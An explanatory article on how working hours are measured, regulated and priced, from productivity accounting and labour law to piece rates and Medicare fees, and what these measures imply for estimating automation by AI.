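# Working hours as a measure of tasks, and what they say about automation by AI

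## What an hour of work measures

Working time is the most widely used measure of human work. Employers pay wages by the hour, labour law limits the hours in a week, and statistical offices divide a country's output by the hours its people worked. Since about 2025, researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) have also described the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and economists who forecast automation estimate what share of all working hours AI could take over. In these uses, an hour can mean the length of one piece of work, part of somebody's week, or time at an employer's disposal, so a figure that is correct for one meaning is often wrong for the others.

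### The labour hour

A labour hour is one hour of work by one person, whatever that person produces. Ten people working for one hour supply ten labour hours, and so does one person working for ten hours. A surgeon's hour counts the same as a cleaner's, or as an hour that a machine operator spends waiting because the machine has broken down.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts coffee breaks, paid travel between job sites and time spent waiting during machine downtime as hours worked, according to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its handbook of methods. It excludes paid leave because workers on leave are not available for production. It includes the hours of self-employed people and of those who work unpaid in a family business.

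The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles comparable statistics, distinguishes between several figures that people often treat as the same, including contractual hours, hours paid and hours actually worked. If an employee on a 40-hour week takes one eight-hour day of paid leave and stays three hours late without extra pay on another day, her contract and payslip both show 40 hours, but she actually worked 35. The OECD prefers hours actually worked for measuring productivity.

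The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates this total, starting from a survey of the hours that employers pay for. It scales the figure down for paid leave and adjusts it for the off-the-clock work of salaried staff. Then it adds the hours of the self-employed and of family workers, and multiplies the weekly total by 52.

### Task duration, time share and total hours

Task duration is the time a person needs to do one instance of a task. The word "instance" matters here. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, distinguish a task such as writing prose from an instance of it, such as writing the third chapter of a particular novel. Time share is the fraction of a worker's total hours that the task takes up, over all its instances. A simple formula connects the two:

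time share = task duration × frequency ÷ total hours

Frequency and total hours must cover the same period. Suppose an office worker processes 60 invoices and writes one report in a 40-hour week.

| Work | Task duration | Times per week | Hours per week | Time share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 10 minutes | 60 | 10 | 25% |
| Report | 6 hours | 1 | 6 | 15% |
| Everything else | varies | varies | 24 | 60% |

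The report is 36 times as long as an invoice and still takes less of her week.

"AI can do tasks of up to one hour" is a claim about task duration, while "AI can do 25% of the hours" is a claim about time share. If the first claim is true of everything this worker does, AI can do the invoices but not the report. The same ability could still cover very different shares of her week, depending on what fills the other 24 hours. If they consist of 24 one-hour tasks, AI could do 34 of her 40 hours, or 85%. If they consist of three eight-hour projects, AI could do only the invoices, which take up 25% of her week.

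The share of working hours that AI can do also doesn't show how long a task it can complete. If AI can do ten hours of a worker's week, those hours could be sixty invoices or a single ten-hour audit, and a system that can handle the invoices may be far from able to do the audit. The share can change just because a task becomes more or less frequent. If the firm starts to receive 120 invoices a week, they fill half of the worker's time, although no task has changed length and no AI system has improved.

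The formula is exact for one person whose times and counts are known, but less reliable with averages over many people, which researchers usually have to use. Suppose one clerk needs 5 minutes per invoice and processes 100 a week, while another needs 15 minutes and processes 40. They spend 500 and 600 minutes on invoices, an average of 550, or about 23% of a 40-hour week. Multiplying their average duration of 10 minutes by their average frequency of 70 gives 700 minutes, or 29%. The product is too high because the faster clerk processes more invoices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own estimates. They cannot tell how large the error is or be sure of its direction, because no source links individual workers' speed to their workload across the whole economy.

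A task's share of working time also depends on the denominator. Hours worked include coffee breaks, so the tasks in a job description never quite fill the day. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that tasks fill seven hours out of eight. A two-hour task is then 25% of the working day but 29% of the time spent on tasks, so readers comparing two studies need to know which share each one reports.

### Why economists count hours

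Hours of work can be added up across a shipyard, a hospital and a law firm, even though ships, operations and contracts can't be. Payrolls and surveys record hours, and multiplying them by wages gives the cost of labour. Money can also be added up, but prices change from year to year for reasons unrelated to how much work people did.

The total is mainly used as the denominator of labour productivity, which is real output (output corrected for price changes) divided by hours worked. If a workshop makes 1,000 chairs in 500 labour hours one year and 1,100 chairs in 500 hours the next, its productivity rises by 10%, from 2 chairs an hour to 2.2. The ratio doesn't show the cause of the rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists better technology, more skilled workers, better management, larger scale and more equipment among the possible causes.

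To separate some of these, the Bureau uses growth accounting, a method that rests on a 1957 model by the economist Robert Solow. In approximate form:

growth of output per hour = growth of total factor productivity + (capital's share of costs × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's share of costs × growth of labour composition)

Total factor productivity is the growth in output not explained by growth in all measured inputs, and labour composition adjusts for the skill of the workforce. Suppose that capital accounts for 40% of the workshop's costs, that its machinery per labour hour grew by 15%, and that the same people worked there in both years. The extra machinery then accounts for 6 of the 10 points of growth. The other 4 are total factor productivity, which may come from a new technique or a better foreman.

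Measuring productivity requires a measure of output that doesn't come from counting labour, and part of the economy has none. Statisticians estimate the output of general government, households and nonprofit institutions mainly from what these pay their workers. Estimated output therefore rises and falls almost automatically with labour input, and measured productivity hardly changes. For that reason, the Bureau leaves these activities out of its business-sector figures. A public school that taught twice as well with the same staff would show almost no productivity gain by this method, whether or not it used AI to improve.

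### Hours of unequal quality

Treating all hours of work as equal is convenient, but a recurring objection is that they can contain different amounts of labour. In 1776, in *Of the Real and Nominal Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith called labour the real measure of what goods are worth in exchange, but he conceded that time alone does not determine how much labour a piece of work contains. An hour of hard work may contain more labour than two easy hours, and an hour in a trade that takes ten years to learn may contain more than a month in an ordinary one. Smith knew of no accurate measure of hardship or ingenuity and left the conversion to "the higgling and bargaining of the market".

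Smith gives the best-known illustration in his next chapter. If hunters usually need twice as much labour to kill a beaver as to kill a deer, one beaver should exchange for two deer. He again allows for exceptions, since the product of one hour of hard work may often exchange for that of two hours of easier work, and unusual dexterity also earns a premium.

David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), thought Smith had confused two measures, the labour it takes to make a good and the labour the good can buy. He argued that a worker who becomes twice as efficient makes twice as much but does not receive twice as much in return. He worried less about differences in the quality of labour, because the market had long ago valued a working jeweller's day above a common labourer's, and that scale changed little. So he could ignore skill when comparing the same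 good at two dates, since it affected the good's value equally at both. If a piece of cloth used to exchange for two pieces of linen and now exchanges for four, either cloth now takes more labour to make or linen takes less.

That argument works as long as the scale doesn't change. It fails when a new technology makes some skills scarcer and others nearly worthless, which is the situation most people who study automation care about.

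Karl Marx, half a century after Ricardo, treated skilled labour as a multiple of simple labour, so that a small quantity of skilled labour equals a larger quantity of simple labour. He thought that a social process the producers do not see sets the multiple, though custom seems to fix it. In his account, only the time needed under normal conditions, with average skill and effort, counts towards value, so a slow worker's cloth is not worth more. When power looms cut the labour of weaving by about half, hand-loom weavers took as long as before, but each hour of their work now counted for half an hour.

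If the market sets how many simple hours a jeweller's hour is worth, then labour hours cannot independently explain market prices, because the measure already includes one set of those prices. This circularity is a serious problem for a theory of value, but it matters much less to a statistician who only wants to add up the labour used in production. Modern growth accounting openly adopts Smith's solution by weighting hours by wages.

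The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the workers in each industry into 192 groups by age (eight bands), education (six levels), sex, and whether they are employees or self-employed. It weights the growth of each group's hours by the group's share of total labour pay, averaged over the two periods compared. The weighted growth rates add up to the growth of what the Bureau calls labour input. Labour composition is the growth of labour input minus the growth of unweighted hours.

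The effect appears even in a firm with only two groups of workers. Assistants work 600 hours at $20 an hour, and engineers work 400 hours at $45. The payroll is $30,000, of which 40% goes to the assistants and 60% to the engineers. The firm then adds 40 hours of work at the same wages.

| Who works the extra 40 hours | Growth of hours | Growth of labour input | Labour composition |
|---|---|---|---|
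| Engineers | 4% | 6.0% | about +2 points |
| Assistants | 4% | 2.7% | about −1.3 points |

If the engineers do the extra work, their hours grow by 10%. Weighted at about 61%, the average of their share of pay before and after the change, this raises labour input by 6%. If the assistants do it, their hours grow by 6.7% and the weight is about 41%, so labour input rises by about 3%. A plain count of hours rises by 4% in either case. The OECD uses the plain count for its international comparisons and accepts that it probably understates what labour contributes.

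Wage weights depend on the assumption that competition makes employers pay each worker the value of what that worker adds. Where a wage reflects discrimination, a strong union or a licensing rule, the weight does too, and an underpaid group's hours look less productive than they are. A worker's weight also stays the same whatever the task, so an engineer's hour spent on an expense claim counts as much as her hour spent checking a bridge, even though the difference between those two hours is most of what matters for a study of automation.

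### Jobs as bundles of tasks

To see that difference, economists had to study the tasks that make up a job. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed viewing work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation, passing on information or resolving a discrepancy. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in the rest, so falling computer prices should shift human work towards nonroutine tasks.

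They tested this by linking job descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an older government catalogue, to census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, routine work declined and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. In their model, changes in tasks explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which counting job titles would not have shown. The evidence is correlational, since nobody can compare the same economy with and without cheap computers, but they checked that rising education and the growing number of women in work could not account for most of the pattern.

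Autor and colleagues' list of what machines could not do is now out of date. Their 2003 examples of nonroutine work included driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque, and machines now do both. Their approach has lasted, and so has a point they made in a footnote, that a machine can take over part of a job without reproducing everything a person does. Cash machines replaced much of the work of bank tellers, though they could not verify a signature or make conversation.

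Most later research of this kind takes its tasks from O\*NET, which succeeded that catalogue and is sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The current release, 31.0, covers 1,016 occupations and contains 18,838 task statements. Handel (2016), in *Stärken und Grenzen des O\*NET-Models*, found many of the survey items vague or overly complex, but their correlations with wages generally sensible. American researchers have few other sources with comparable breadth.

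O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file has scales for a task's importance, relevance and frequency, but none for how long the task takes. Every published time share for American occupations therefore relies on an estimate or assumption about the duration in the formula above.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) follows a common definition in which a task is "exposed" to AI if access to a current system could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality, whether or not any workplace uses one. An AI system's "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long a task takes a human when researchers predict that the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. An analyst needs the office worker's time shares, the 25% and the 15%, to convert exposure into hours of her week. A time horizon should be compared with the task durations, the ten minutes and the six hours.

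## Why employment law and pay contracts count hours

Task durations and time shares describe what workers do with their hours, but most employment contracts don't specify this. An employer who hires an office worker for a year cannot list in advance every invoice and report she will work on. He buys her availability for, say, 40 hours a week and decides later what she should do in that time.

### What an employment contract sells

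*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because buying every piece of work on a market is costly. Buyers would have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces all these contracts with one. The worker agrees to obey the employer's directions within limits in return for pay, and the contract only needs to state the limits. This suits an employer who doesn't yet know what work he will want done, and a worker who doesn't much mind which of several tasks she does.

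Coase found the same idea in the law of his day. An employer could tell an employee what to do, how to do it and when to work "within the hours of service", whereas a contractor promised a result and managed his own work. If replacing a boiler takes two days instead of one, a self-employed plumber working for a fixed price bears the cost of the extra day, but if he is an employee on a daily wage, his employer pays for it.

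Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, modeled this distinction by comparing a sales contract with an employment contract. He worked out when the employment contract is better and how far the employer's authority should extend. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that tomorrow one of two tasks will be worth $300 to a shop owner and the other $100, with equal chances, and that either task takes effort that his assistant values at $120. If they fix the task today, it will be worth $200 on average, or $80 more than the effort. If the owner can wait until tomorrow to choose, he can pick the $300 task, which is worth $180 more than the effort.

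Suppose one of the tasks is dangerous and its true cost to the assistant is $400. An owner who has already agreed on a wage will still order it whenever it is the $300 task. The average joint gain then falls to $40, and the owner and assistant would do better with a contract that excludes the dangerous task.

If a fixed wage covers the whole day, the employer pays nothing extra for an eleventh hour of work. He may therefore ask for it even when it is worth much less to him than an hour of rest is to a tired worker. A limit on hours prevents this, and an overtime premium makes him pay for the extra hour.

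This explains why two people might agree on a limit, but not why a government should impose one. According to Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, a history published by the US Department of Labor, Commissioner of Labor Statistics Isador Lubin told Congress that during a depression firms succeeded by overworking people rather than by being efficient. Competition, he said, forced employers with higher standards to do the same. A legal limit that applies to all firms removes the advantage of overworking people.

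### Four ways to limit hours

Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847 capped hours in textile mills. The International Labour Organization (ILO) set an eight-hour day for industry in its first treaty, the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919*. The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 makes long weeks more expensive for employers through an overtime rule, now in the U.S. Code's *Maximum hours* section. The European Union's Working Time Directive of 2003 limits average weekly hours and sets minimum rest periods.

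| Law | Hours it counts | Limit or premium | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Hours Act | Work in textile mills by women and by people aged 13 to 18 | 63 hours a week from July 1847, 58 from May 1848 | Adult men |
| ILO convention | Work in industry, including mines, construction and transport | 8 hours a day and 48 a week; at least 1.25 times normal pay for permitted overtime | Managers, confidential staff, family businesses |
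| US act, current rule | Hours worked in a week | No cap; at least 1.5 times the regular rate after 40 hours | Executive, administrative and professional staff who meet tests of duties and pay |
| EU directive | Time spent working at the employer's disposal | 48 hours a week on average, overtime included; 11 hours' rest a day | Senior managers and others who set their own hours; individuals who opt out where national law allows |

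Mill owners could easily evade the British limit. A factory inspector quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act* explains that a 58-hour week with a short Saturday amounted to ten hours a day. But the law allowed work at any time between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m., so some mill owners used relays, sending workers out at different times of day and calling them back later.

Lord Ashley, a leading campaigner for the act, described the results to Parliament in March 1850, in a debate printed in Hansard's *House Of Commons*. In one factory, 335 women and young people worked in relays, and some lived two miles away, so a free half hour was of little use to them. A mill owner with more than 1,000 workers boasted that under such a system he could cheat even an inspector who lived in the mill. A court had ruled that the wording of the law did not clearly forbid relays.

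Parliament responded by restricting when people could work. From 1850, women and young people could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. That allowed ten and a half hours of work a day, slightly more than before. But an inspector who found a woman at a loom at 7 p.m. could now tell that her employer was breaking the law without working out how many hours she had worked that day.

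The ILO convention takes the same approach. Employers must post the times at which work and breaks begin and end, and employing anyone outside those times is an offence. They must also record additional hours. Shift workers may exceed the limits if their average over three weeks or less stays within them, and in processes that cannot stop, the average may reach 56 hours a week. Three crews working 56 hours each cover all 168 hours of the week, so they can keep a furnace running without a break. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and its original terms allowed 60 hours in British India and did not cover China.

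American law allows a 60-hour week if the employer pays overtime. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 originally set the overtime threshold at 44 hours and, as Grossman notes, covered industries with only about a fifth of the labour force. Its supporters hoped that shorter hours would create jobs for the unemployed. For a worker earning $20 an hour, ten overtime hours at time and a half cost the employer $300, while ten ordinary hours from another worker cost $200. Hiring is cheaper unless recruitment, training and benefits cost $100 or more, as they often do when the extra work is temporary.

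The period over which employers count hours also varies. US hospitals may agree with staff to use 14 days instead of a week, paying overtime after 8 hours in a day or 80 in the period. For public firefighters, the threshold can be 212 hours in 28 days, an average of 53 a week. The EU directive normally allows averaging hours over up to four months. Ten weeks of 55 hours followed by seven weeks of 38 average exactly 48, so a worker can work long weeks for more than two months without exceeding the weekly limit.

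Exemptions matter as much as the limits. Salaried Americans who earn less than a set amount qualify for overtime whatever their duties. The share of full-time salaried workers who qualify this way has fallen from nearly 63% in 1975 to 8% now, according to *Takano, Adams, Sanders Reintroduce Restoring Overtime Pay Act* (2026), a press release from Mark Takano's office for a bill that would raise the threshold. Higher earners can still qualify because of the kind of work they do.

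### When waiting counts as work

A person can be at work without doing any task. The ILO's *Hours of Work (Commerce and Offices) Convention, 1930* defines hours of work as the time during which people are "at the disposal of the employer". By that definition, a shop assistant with no customers is working. The definition is harder to apply when the employer only partly restricts a person's freedom.

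EU law has no category between working time and rest, so every on-call hour counts as one or the other. In the 2003 Jaeger case, the EU Court of Justice decided that a doctor on call in a hospital is working the whole time, even while asleep in a room the hospital provides. In 2018 it ruled the same way for a Belgian firefighter who waited at home but had to reach the station within eight minutes.

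In 2021 the Court ruled that standby counts as working time only if the employer's constraints very significantly affect a person's freedom to use the time. The case concerned a Slovenian technician who had an hour to return to his transmitter station when called, and the Court left the national court to apply the test. The directive does not generally regulate pay, so countries may let employers pay less for on-call hours in which no work is done. An hour that a doctor spends asleep on call can therefore count as a full hour towards the 48-hour limit but be paid as half an hour.

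The encyclopedia entry *Fair Labor Standards Act* points out that the American statute doesn't define "work", which has left the question to judges. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that company firefighters could be working while they waited for an alarm, since an employer may hire someone to do nothing but wait. In IBP v. Alvarez (2005), which concerned a few minutes at a meat plant, the Court held that walking to the production line after putting on required protective gear counted as work, but waiting to put on the first piece did not.

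On-call hours make it harder to estimate what AI could save. Suppose a doctor is on call for twelve hours and treats patients for two of them. If a new tool halves the treatment time, she gains an hour of rest, but the hospital still needs her there for twelve hours.

### The duty to record hours

A weekly limit is hard to enforce if nobody knows how long people work. Deutsche Bank's Spanish subsidiary used a computer application that recorded whole-day absences but not the hours staff worked on other days. The trade union federation CCOO sued, and the Spanish court asked the EU Court of Justice whether EU law required more. The Spanish court cited a national survey showing that employers had failed to record 53.7% of overtime hours.

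In May 2019, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in CCOO v Deutsche Bank that member states must require employers to set up an "objective, reliable and accessible" system for measuring each worker's daily hours. Spain's Supreme Court had read national law as requiring employers to record only overtime. The EU court objected that employers cannot identify overtime without first counting a worker's normal hours. Governments may adapt the details to a firm's size and sector, but cost alone does not excuse them from the duty.

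The ruling covers only how long people work. A bank can comply fully by recording that an analyst worked from nine to six, without recording whether her report took two hours or seven.

### Paying for time and paying for output

An employer who directs people's time can pay them on some basis other than time. Coase pointed out that employees may live mainly on a share of the profits, while a contractor may receive a fixed sum. Employers have long set factory workers' hours while paying them by the piece.

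US employers have to count hours even when they pay by the piece. Suppose a worker earns $800 from piecework in a 50-hour week, an average of $16 an hour. Her employer owes her an extra $8, half that average, for each of the ten hours beyond 40, which brings her pay to $880. Alternatively, they can agree beforehand on one and a half times the usual rate for pieces made during overtime, which gives the same total if she works at a steady pace.

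The argument against paying by time is that it gives a worker no direct financial reason to make twelve pieces rather than ten. The employer has to rely on supervision, the prospect of promotion, the threat of dismissal or the worker's pride in the work.

The best-known evidence comes from Safelite, an American company that installs car windshields. In 1994 and 1995, it switched its installers from hourly wages to pay per windshield, with a guaranteed minimum close to their old pay. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), Edward Lazear followed about 3,000 workers over 19 months. The company introduced the scheme in different places at different times, so he could compare installers on both systems in the same month.

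Output per worker rose by 44%. To separate the effect of incentives from changes in the workforce, Lazear compared the same people before and after the switch, and found that they installed about 22% more. So roughly half of the gain came from incentives. He attributed much of the rest to fast workers having more reason to join the company and to stay. An individual installer's pay rose by about 10%, less than output, and the company's profits increased.

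Nobody assigned installers to the two pay systems at random, but comparing the same people under both removes the most obvious source of error. It is harder to tell how many other jobs resemble this one. Windshields are easy to count, and a faulty one is easy to trace to its installer. Safelite made installers redo defective work in their own time, which discouraged them from rushing.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered jobs in which the employer can measure only part of what matters. If only one of a worker's activities raises her pay, she shifts effort to it from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect their students' curiosity or clear speech because the tests don't cover them.

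Suppose a call-centre worker can rush through twelve calls an hour or take eight and solve each caller's problem. A rushed call is worth $2 to the company and a solved one $4. If the company pays her $2 a call, rushing earns her $24 an hour instead of $16, but the company gets $24 of value instead of $32. A wage of $20 an hour removes her reason to rush. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some of the output well. They assumed that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and their argument is weaker where that is false or where quality is easy to check.

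Hourly pay makes most sense in jobs with many duties that are hard to measure, and we can learn little about such jobs from Safelite's results. But the results show that the amount of work done in an hour can change by a fifth with the same people and the same tools, which is a problem for any measure based on a fixed human working speed.

### Proposals for a 32-hour week

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano announced that they were reintroducing the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act. Sanders argued that the financial gains from AI and robotics should benefit working families and "not just a handful of billionaires", according to his office's *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*. Large union organisations, including the AFL-CIO, support the bill.

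Sataua (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring...* that the 32-hour workweek bill would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 in stages over about four years. Employers would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve, and they could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change. They could still schedule longer weeks if they paid the overtime. Takano first introduced the bill in 2021, and Congress has not passed it. Rosanes (2026), in *32-hour workweek bill revives an old benefits eligibility question*, thinks the new version is also unlikely to pass.

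The main objection to a 32-hour week without a pay cut is that it would raise employers' labour costs. At a 2024 hearing on an earlier version of the bill, Senator Bill Cassidy, the committee's senior Republican, warned that small businesses with thin margins would have to find more workers to cover the lost hours. A worker who earns $1,000 for 40 hours costs $25 an hour. If she earns the same for 32 hours, she costs $31.25 an hour, which is 25% more. If her employer still needs her for 40 hours, eight hours of overtime at one and a half times the new rate add $375 to the weekly bill. She would have to produce 25% more per hour in a 32-hour week to keep the labour cost per unit of output unchanged.

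Supporters reply that output need not fall in proportion to hours. Lord Ashley made this argument in 1850 with figures from a cotton mill, where cutting spinners' time by one sixth had reduced their output by only one tenth. That implies about 8% more output per hour, well short of the 20% needed to make up for the lost time. Ashley was an advocate choosing his examples, and mill owners had also sped up their machines.

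Modern trials have better data but a similar weakness. In *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (2025), Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues studied 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that shortened the week without cutting pay. Burnout fell and job satisfaction rose compared with employees at 12 companies that made no change. But the organisations had volunteered, and those that expected to manage with fewer hours were the most likely to volunteer. So although the results are good evidence about well-being, they are only weak evidence of what would happen at a hospital or bus company that was required to shorten its week.

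Whether AI could make up the missing output depends on the job. According to Sataua, Schor estimated in 2026 that over the next ten years, higher productivity from AI could make a 32-hour week possible for 28% of US workers, or about 35 million people. But the bill applies to employees who already qualify for overtime, including many shop assistants, care workers and warehouse staff. It leaves out exempt managers and professionals, whose office work is often easier for current AI to speed up.

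Spain came closer to a shorter legal week, though AI was not its government's main argument. Its bill would have cut the maximum week from 40 hours to 37.5 without loss of pay and required digital records of working time. Employers' groups objected to the cost for small firms, and in September 2025 the lower house rejected the bill by 178 votes to 170.

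## How a task is given an official number of hours

A standard time is an official or agreed number of minutes or hours that a task should take. Unlike a limit on the working week, it applies to a particular task rather than to all of a person's working time. Many factories that pay by the piece, insurers that pay for each operation and courts that order one side to pay the other's lawyers use standard times to set the pay or fee, however long the person actually took. Whoever sets a standard time usually does so by timing or questioning people who will gain or lose money from the result.

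### Time study

In the 1880s Frederick Winslow Taylor, an engineer at a Philadelphia steelworks, began timing workers with a stopwatch to find out how much they could do in a day. Factories still use versions of his method. An observer divides the job into short steps, times each step over many repetitions and adds up the averages. She then makes two corrections:

standard time = observed time × pace rating × (1 + allowance)

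The pace rating compares the worker with an imagined normal worker, who is trained and works at a speed she could keep up all day. A rating of 110% means the observer thinks this worker is 10% faster than normal. The allowance covers rest, personal needs and unavoidable delays. If a worker takes 10 minutes per piece, a 110% rating raises the time to 11 minutes, and a 15% allowance raises it to 12.65. A manager would expect about 38 pieces in an eight-hour shift based on this standard, rather than the 48 he would expect from the stopwatch reading alone.

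Although the ten minutes were measured, the 110% rating is the observer's opinion. An observer who rated the same worker at 90% would set the standard at 10.35 minutes, which is 18% lower. Without a rating, though, a worker could lengthen the standard by slowing down while someone was watching. Some firms use published tables instead. Methods-Time Measurement, a system from the 1940s, lists times for movements such as reaching and grasping in units of 0.036 seconds, and an engineer adds them up without timing anyone. This avoids arguments over one worker's pace, but the people who made the tables also had to decide what pace was normal.

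Suppose an insurer pays a clerk for 12.65 minutes per claim form, and an AI tool halves the time she needs. Until the insurer times the job again, she can earn two hours' pay in one hour. Employers usually reserve the right to retime a job when its tools or methods change, so the insurer can do this if it installed the tool itself. The standard then falls to about 6.3 minutes, and the insurer keeps the gain. If the clerk found the tool herself, she keeps the gain until the insurer finds out.

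### Fair piece rates in Britain

British law lets some employers meet the minimum wage by paying for each piece of work, if they don't control the worker's hours. Home workers are the usual example. *The National Minimum Wage Regulations 2015* call this "rated output work". The contract cannot set minimum or maximum hours for it, and the employer must first give the worker a written notice of the average speed and the price per piece. According to the government's guide *Minimum wage for different types of work*, a worker who doesn't get a complete notice can claim hourly pay instead.

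To set the price, the employer first tests how fast people work. He can test everyone who does the job or a typical sample of them, but not only his fastest workers. HMRC, the tax authority that enforces the minimum wage, gives an example in *NMWM03160*, a page of its internal manual. Five workers produce 12 items an hour each and ten produce 10 each. Together they make 160 items an hour, an average of 10.67 each.

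The employer then divides this average by 1.2, which gives 8.89 items an hour, and divides the hourly minimum wage by the result. The minimum wage for people aged 21 and over has been £12.71 since April 2026, according to the government's press release *National Living Wage increases to £12.71 per hour* (2026). The lowest legal price is therefore £1.43 an item, rounded up to the next penny. At that price, workers who make 10 items an hour earn £14.30 an hour, and those who make 12 earn £17.16.

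The government includes the 1.2 so that new workers don't lose out because they are still slow. With it, anyone who works at 83% of the average speed or more earns at least the minimum wage. A worker who makes only eight items an hour earns £11.44, which is less than the hourly minimum wage but still legal.

The law can do this because it replaces her real hours with calculated ones, set at 120% of the time an average worker would have needed for the same output. In an older example from HMRC's *National Minimum Wage Manual*, a worker processes 525 items at a job where the average is 10 an hour. An average worker would need 52.5 hours, so the law treats the worker as having worked 63 hours, "regardless of how long it actually takes".

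The government usually changes the wage used to set the price every April. The adult rate will rise to £13.21 in April 2027, according to the Resolution Foundation's *It's good to be flexible* (2026). The lowest legal price in the example will then rise to £1.49 without a new test. The speed has no fixed schedule, but under the guide employers must test it again if the work changes significantly, and HMRC expects them to retest "from time to time".

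Suppose home workers write captions for photographs at an average of 10 an hour. At the lowest legal price of £1.53 a caption, an average worker earns £15.30 an hour. If an AI tool doubles everyone's speed, she earns £30.60 an hour until the employer retests. The new test gives an average of 20 an hour, which lowers the minimum price to 77p. If the employer lowers his price to match, she earns £15.40 an hour and he pays about half as much per caption as before. The employer decides when to retest, so he has a good reason to do it soon after the work gets faster and to put it off if the work gets slower.

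The rule works less well if only half of the workers have the tool. The average is then 15 captions an hour and the minimum price is £1.02 a caption, so those without the tool earn £10.20 an hour, well below the minimum wage. It isn't clear whether the employer may test the two groups together. The regulations require a test in "similar physical conditions", and two people at identical desks with different software seem to meet that. HMRC's guidance refers more broadly to "similar circumstances", which would mean testing them separately. If a worker challenges the test in court, the employer has to prove that it was fair.

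### Medicare's minutes

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities, pays doctors a set fee for each of several thousand services. As Cheney (2025) explains, each service has relative value units for the doctor's work, for the costs of running a practice and for malpractice insurance. Apart from a regional adjustment, the calculation is:

fee = (work units + practice units + malpractice units) × conversion factor

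The conversion factor is a dollar amount that applies to all services. The work units depend on how many minutes a service takes and how demanding those minutes are. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has historically relied on surveys by the American Medical Association (AMA), according to TechTarget. Medical societies ask doctors who perform a service how much time they spend before, during and after the procedure, and how the service compares with a familiar one. An AMA committee discusses the answers and recommends a value, which CMS can accept or reject. For 2027, CMS proposed to accept 88% of the committee's recommendations, according to the AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026).

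CMS doesn't review every service every year, so if doctors get faster between reviews, Medicare keeps paying for minutes they no longer spend. The American College of Cardiology's *Efficiency Adjustment Explainer* (2025) describes how CMS regards this as overpayment. In 2026, CMS therefore made a 2.5% cut to the work units and intra-service time (the minutes spent performing the service) of nearly all services that doctors don't bill by time. It plans to repeat this "efficiency adjustment" every three years, according to the college's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025).

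CMS got the 2.5% by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, an index of doctors' costs, as McDermott+'s *A Halloween “treat”* explains. That adjustment comes from total factor productivity in the private nonfarm economy, not from timing doctors, so the official length of an operation fell partly because factories and shops became more productive.

The example is a procedure with 2.00 work units and 40 minutes of intra-service time in 2025. The last column includes only the payment for the doctor's work.

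| Year | Official minutes | Work units | Conversion factor | Payment for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 40 | 2.00 | $32.35 | $64.70 |
| 2026 | 39 | 1.95 | $33.40 | $65.13 |
| 2027 | 39 | 1.95 | $32.63 | $63.63 |

The payment rose in 2026 despite the cut because Congress had added 2.5% to the conversion factor for one year. The 2027 factor reported in Blake's *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (2026) is 2.31% lower. According to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), this is mostly because the one-year increase expires. The fall in 2027 therefore has little to do with how long doctors' work takes. The next efficiency adjustment is due in 2029, on a three-year cycle.

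In the 2027 rule, CMS addressed minutes it thinks it pays for twice. If a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will pay 20% less for the cheaper of the two, because CMS believes the procedure's value already includes some of the visit's work. For a $150 procedure and a $100 visit, the total falls from $250 to $230. CMS had first proposed a 50% cut, which would have lowered the total to $200. The AMA objected that the values of the procedures most affected already leave out the work of the visit.

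If AI halves the real time of the 40-minute procedure, Medicare goes on paying $63.63 for the work. The doctor keeps the gain, or the hospital does if it employs her on a salary. With only a 2.5% cut every three years, halving the official time would take 28 cuts, the last in 2107.

A new survey of that service works much faster. After one such review, Medicare cut the work units for standard cataract surgery by 14% in 2020, from 8.52 to 7.35. But a service that takes half as long may not lose half its value. If AI takes over the easy parts, doctors can reasonably argue that the remaining minutes are more demanding. Taxpayers may not gain much, because the law requires CMS to offset changes in values so that total spending stays roughly the same. A cut to one service therefore raises the conversion factor for all services, which moves most of the savings to other doctors. The AMA attributes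 part of a proposed 0.53% increase in the 2027 factor to savings from services its committee had reviewed.

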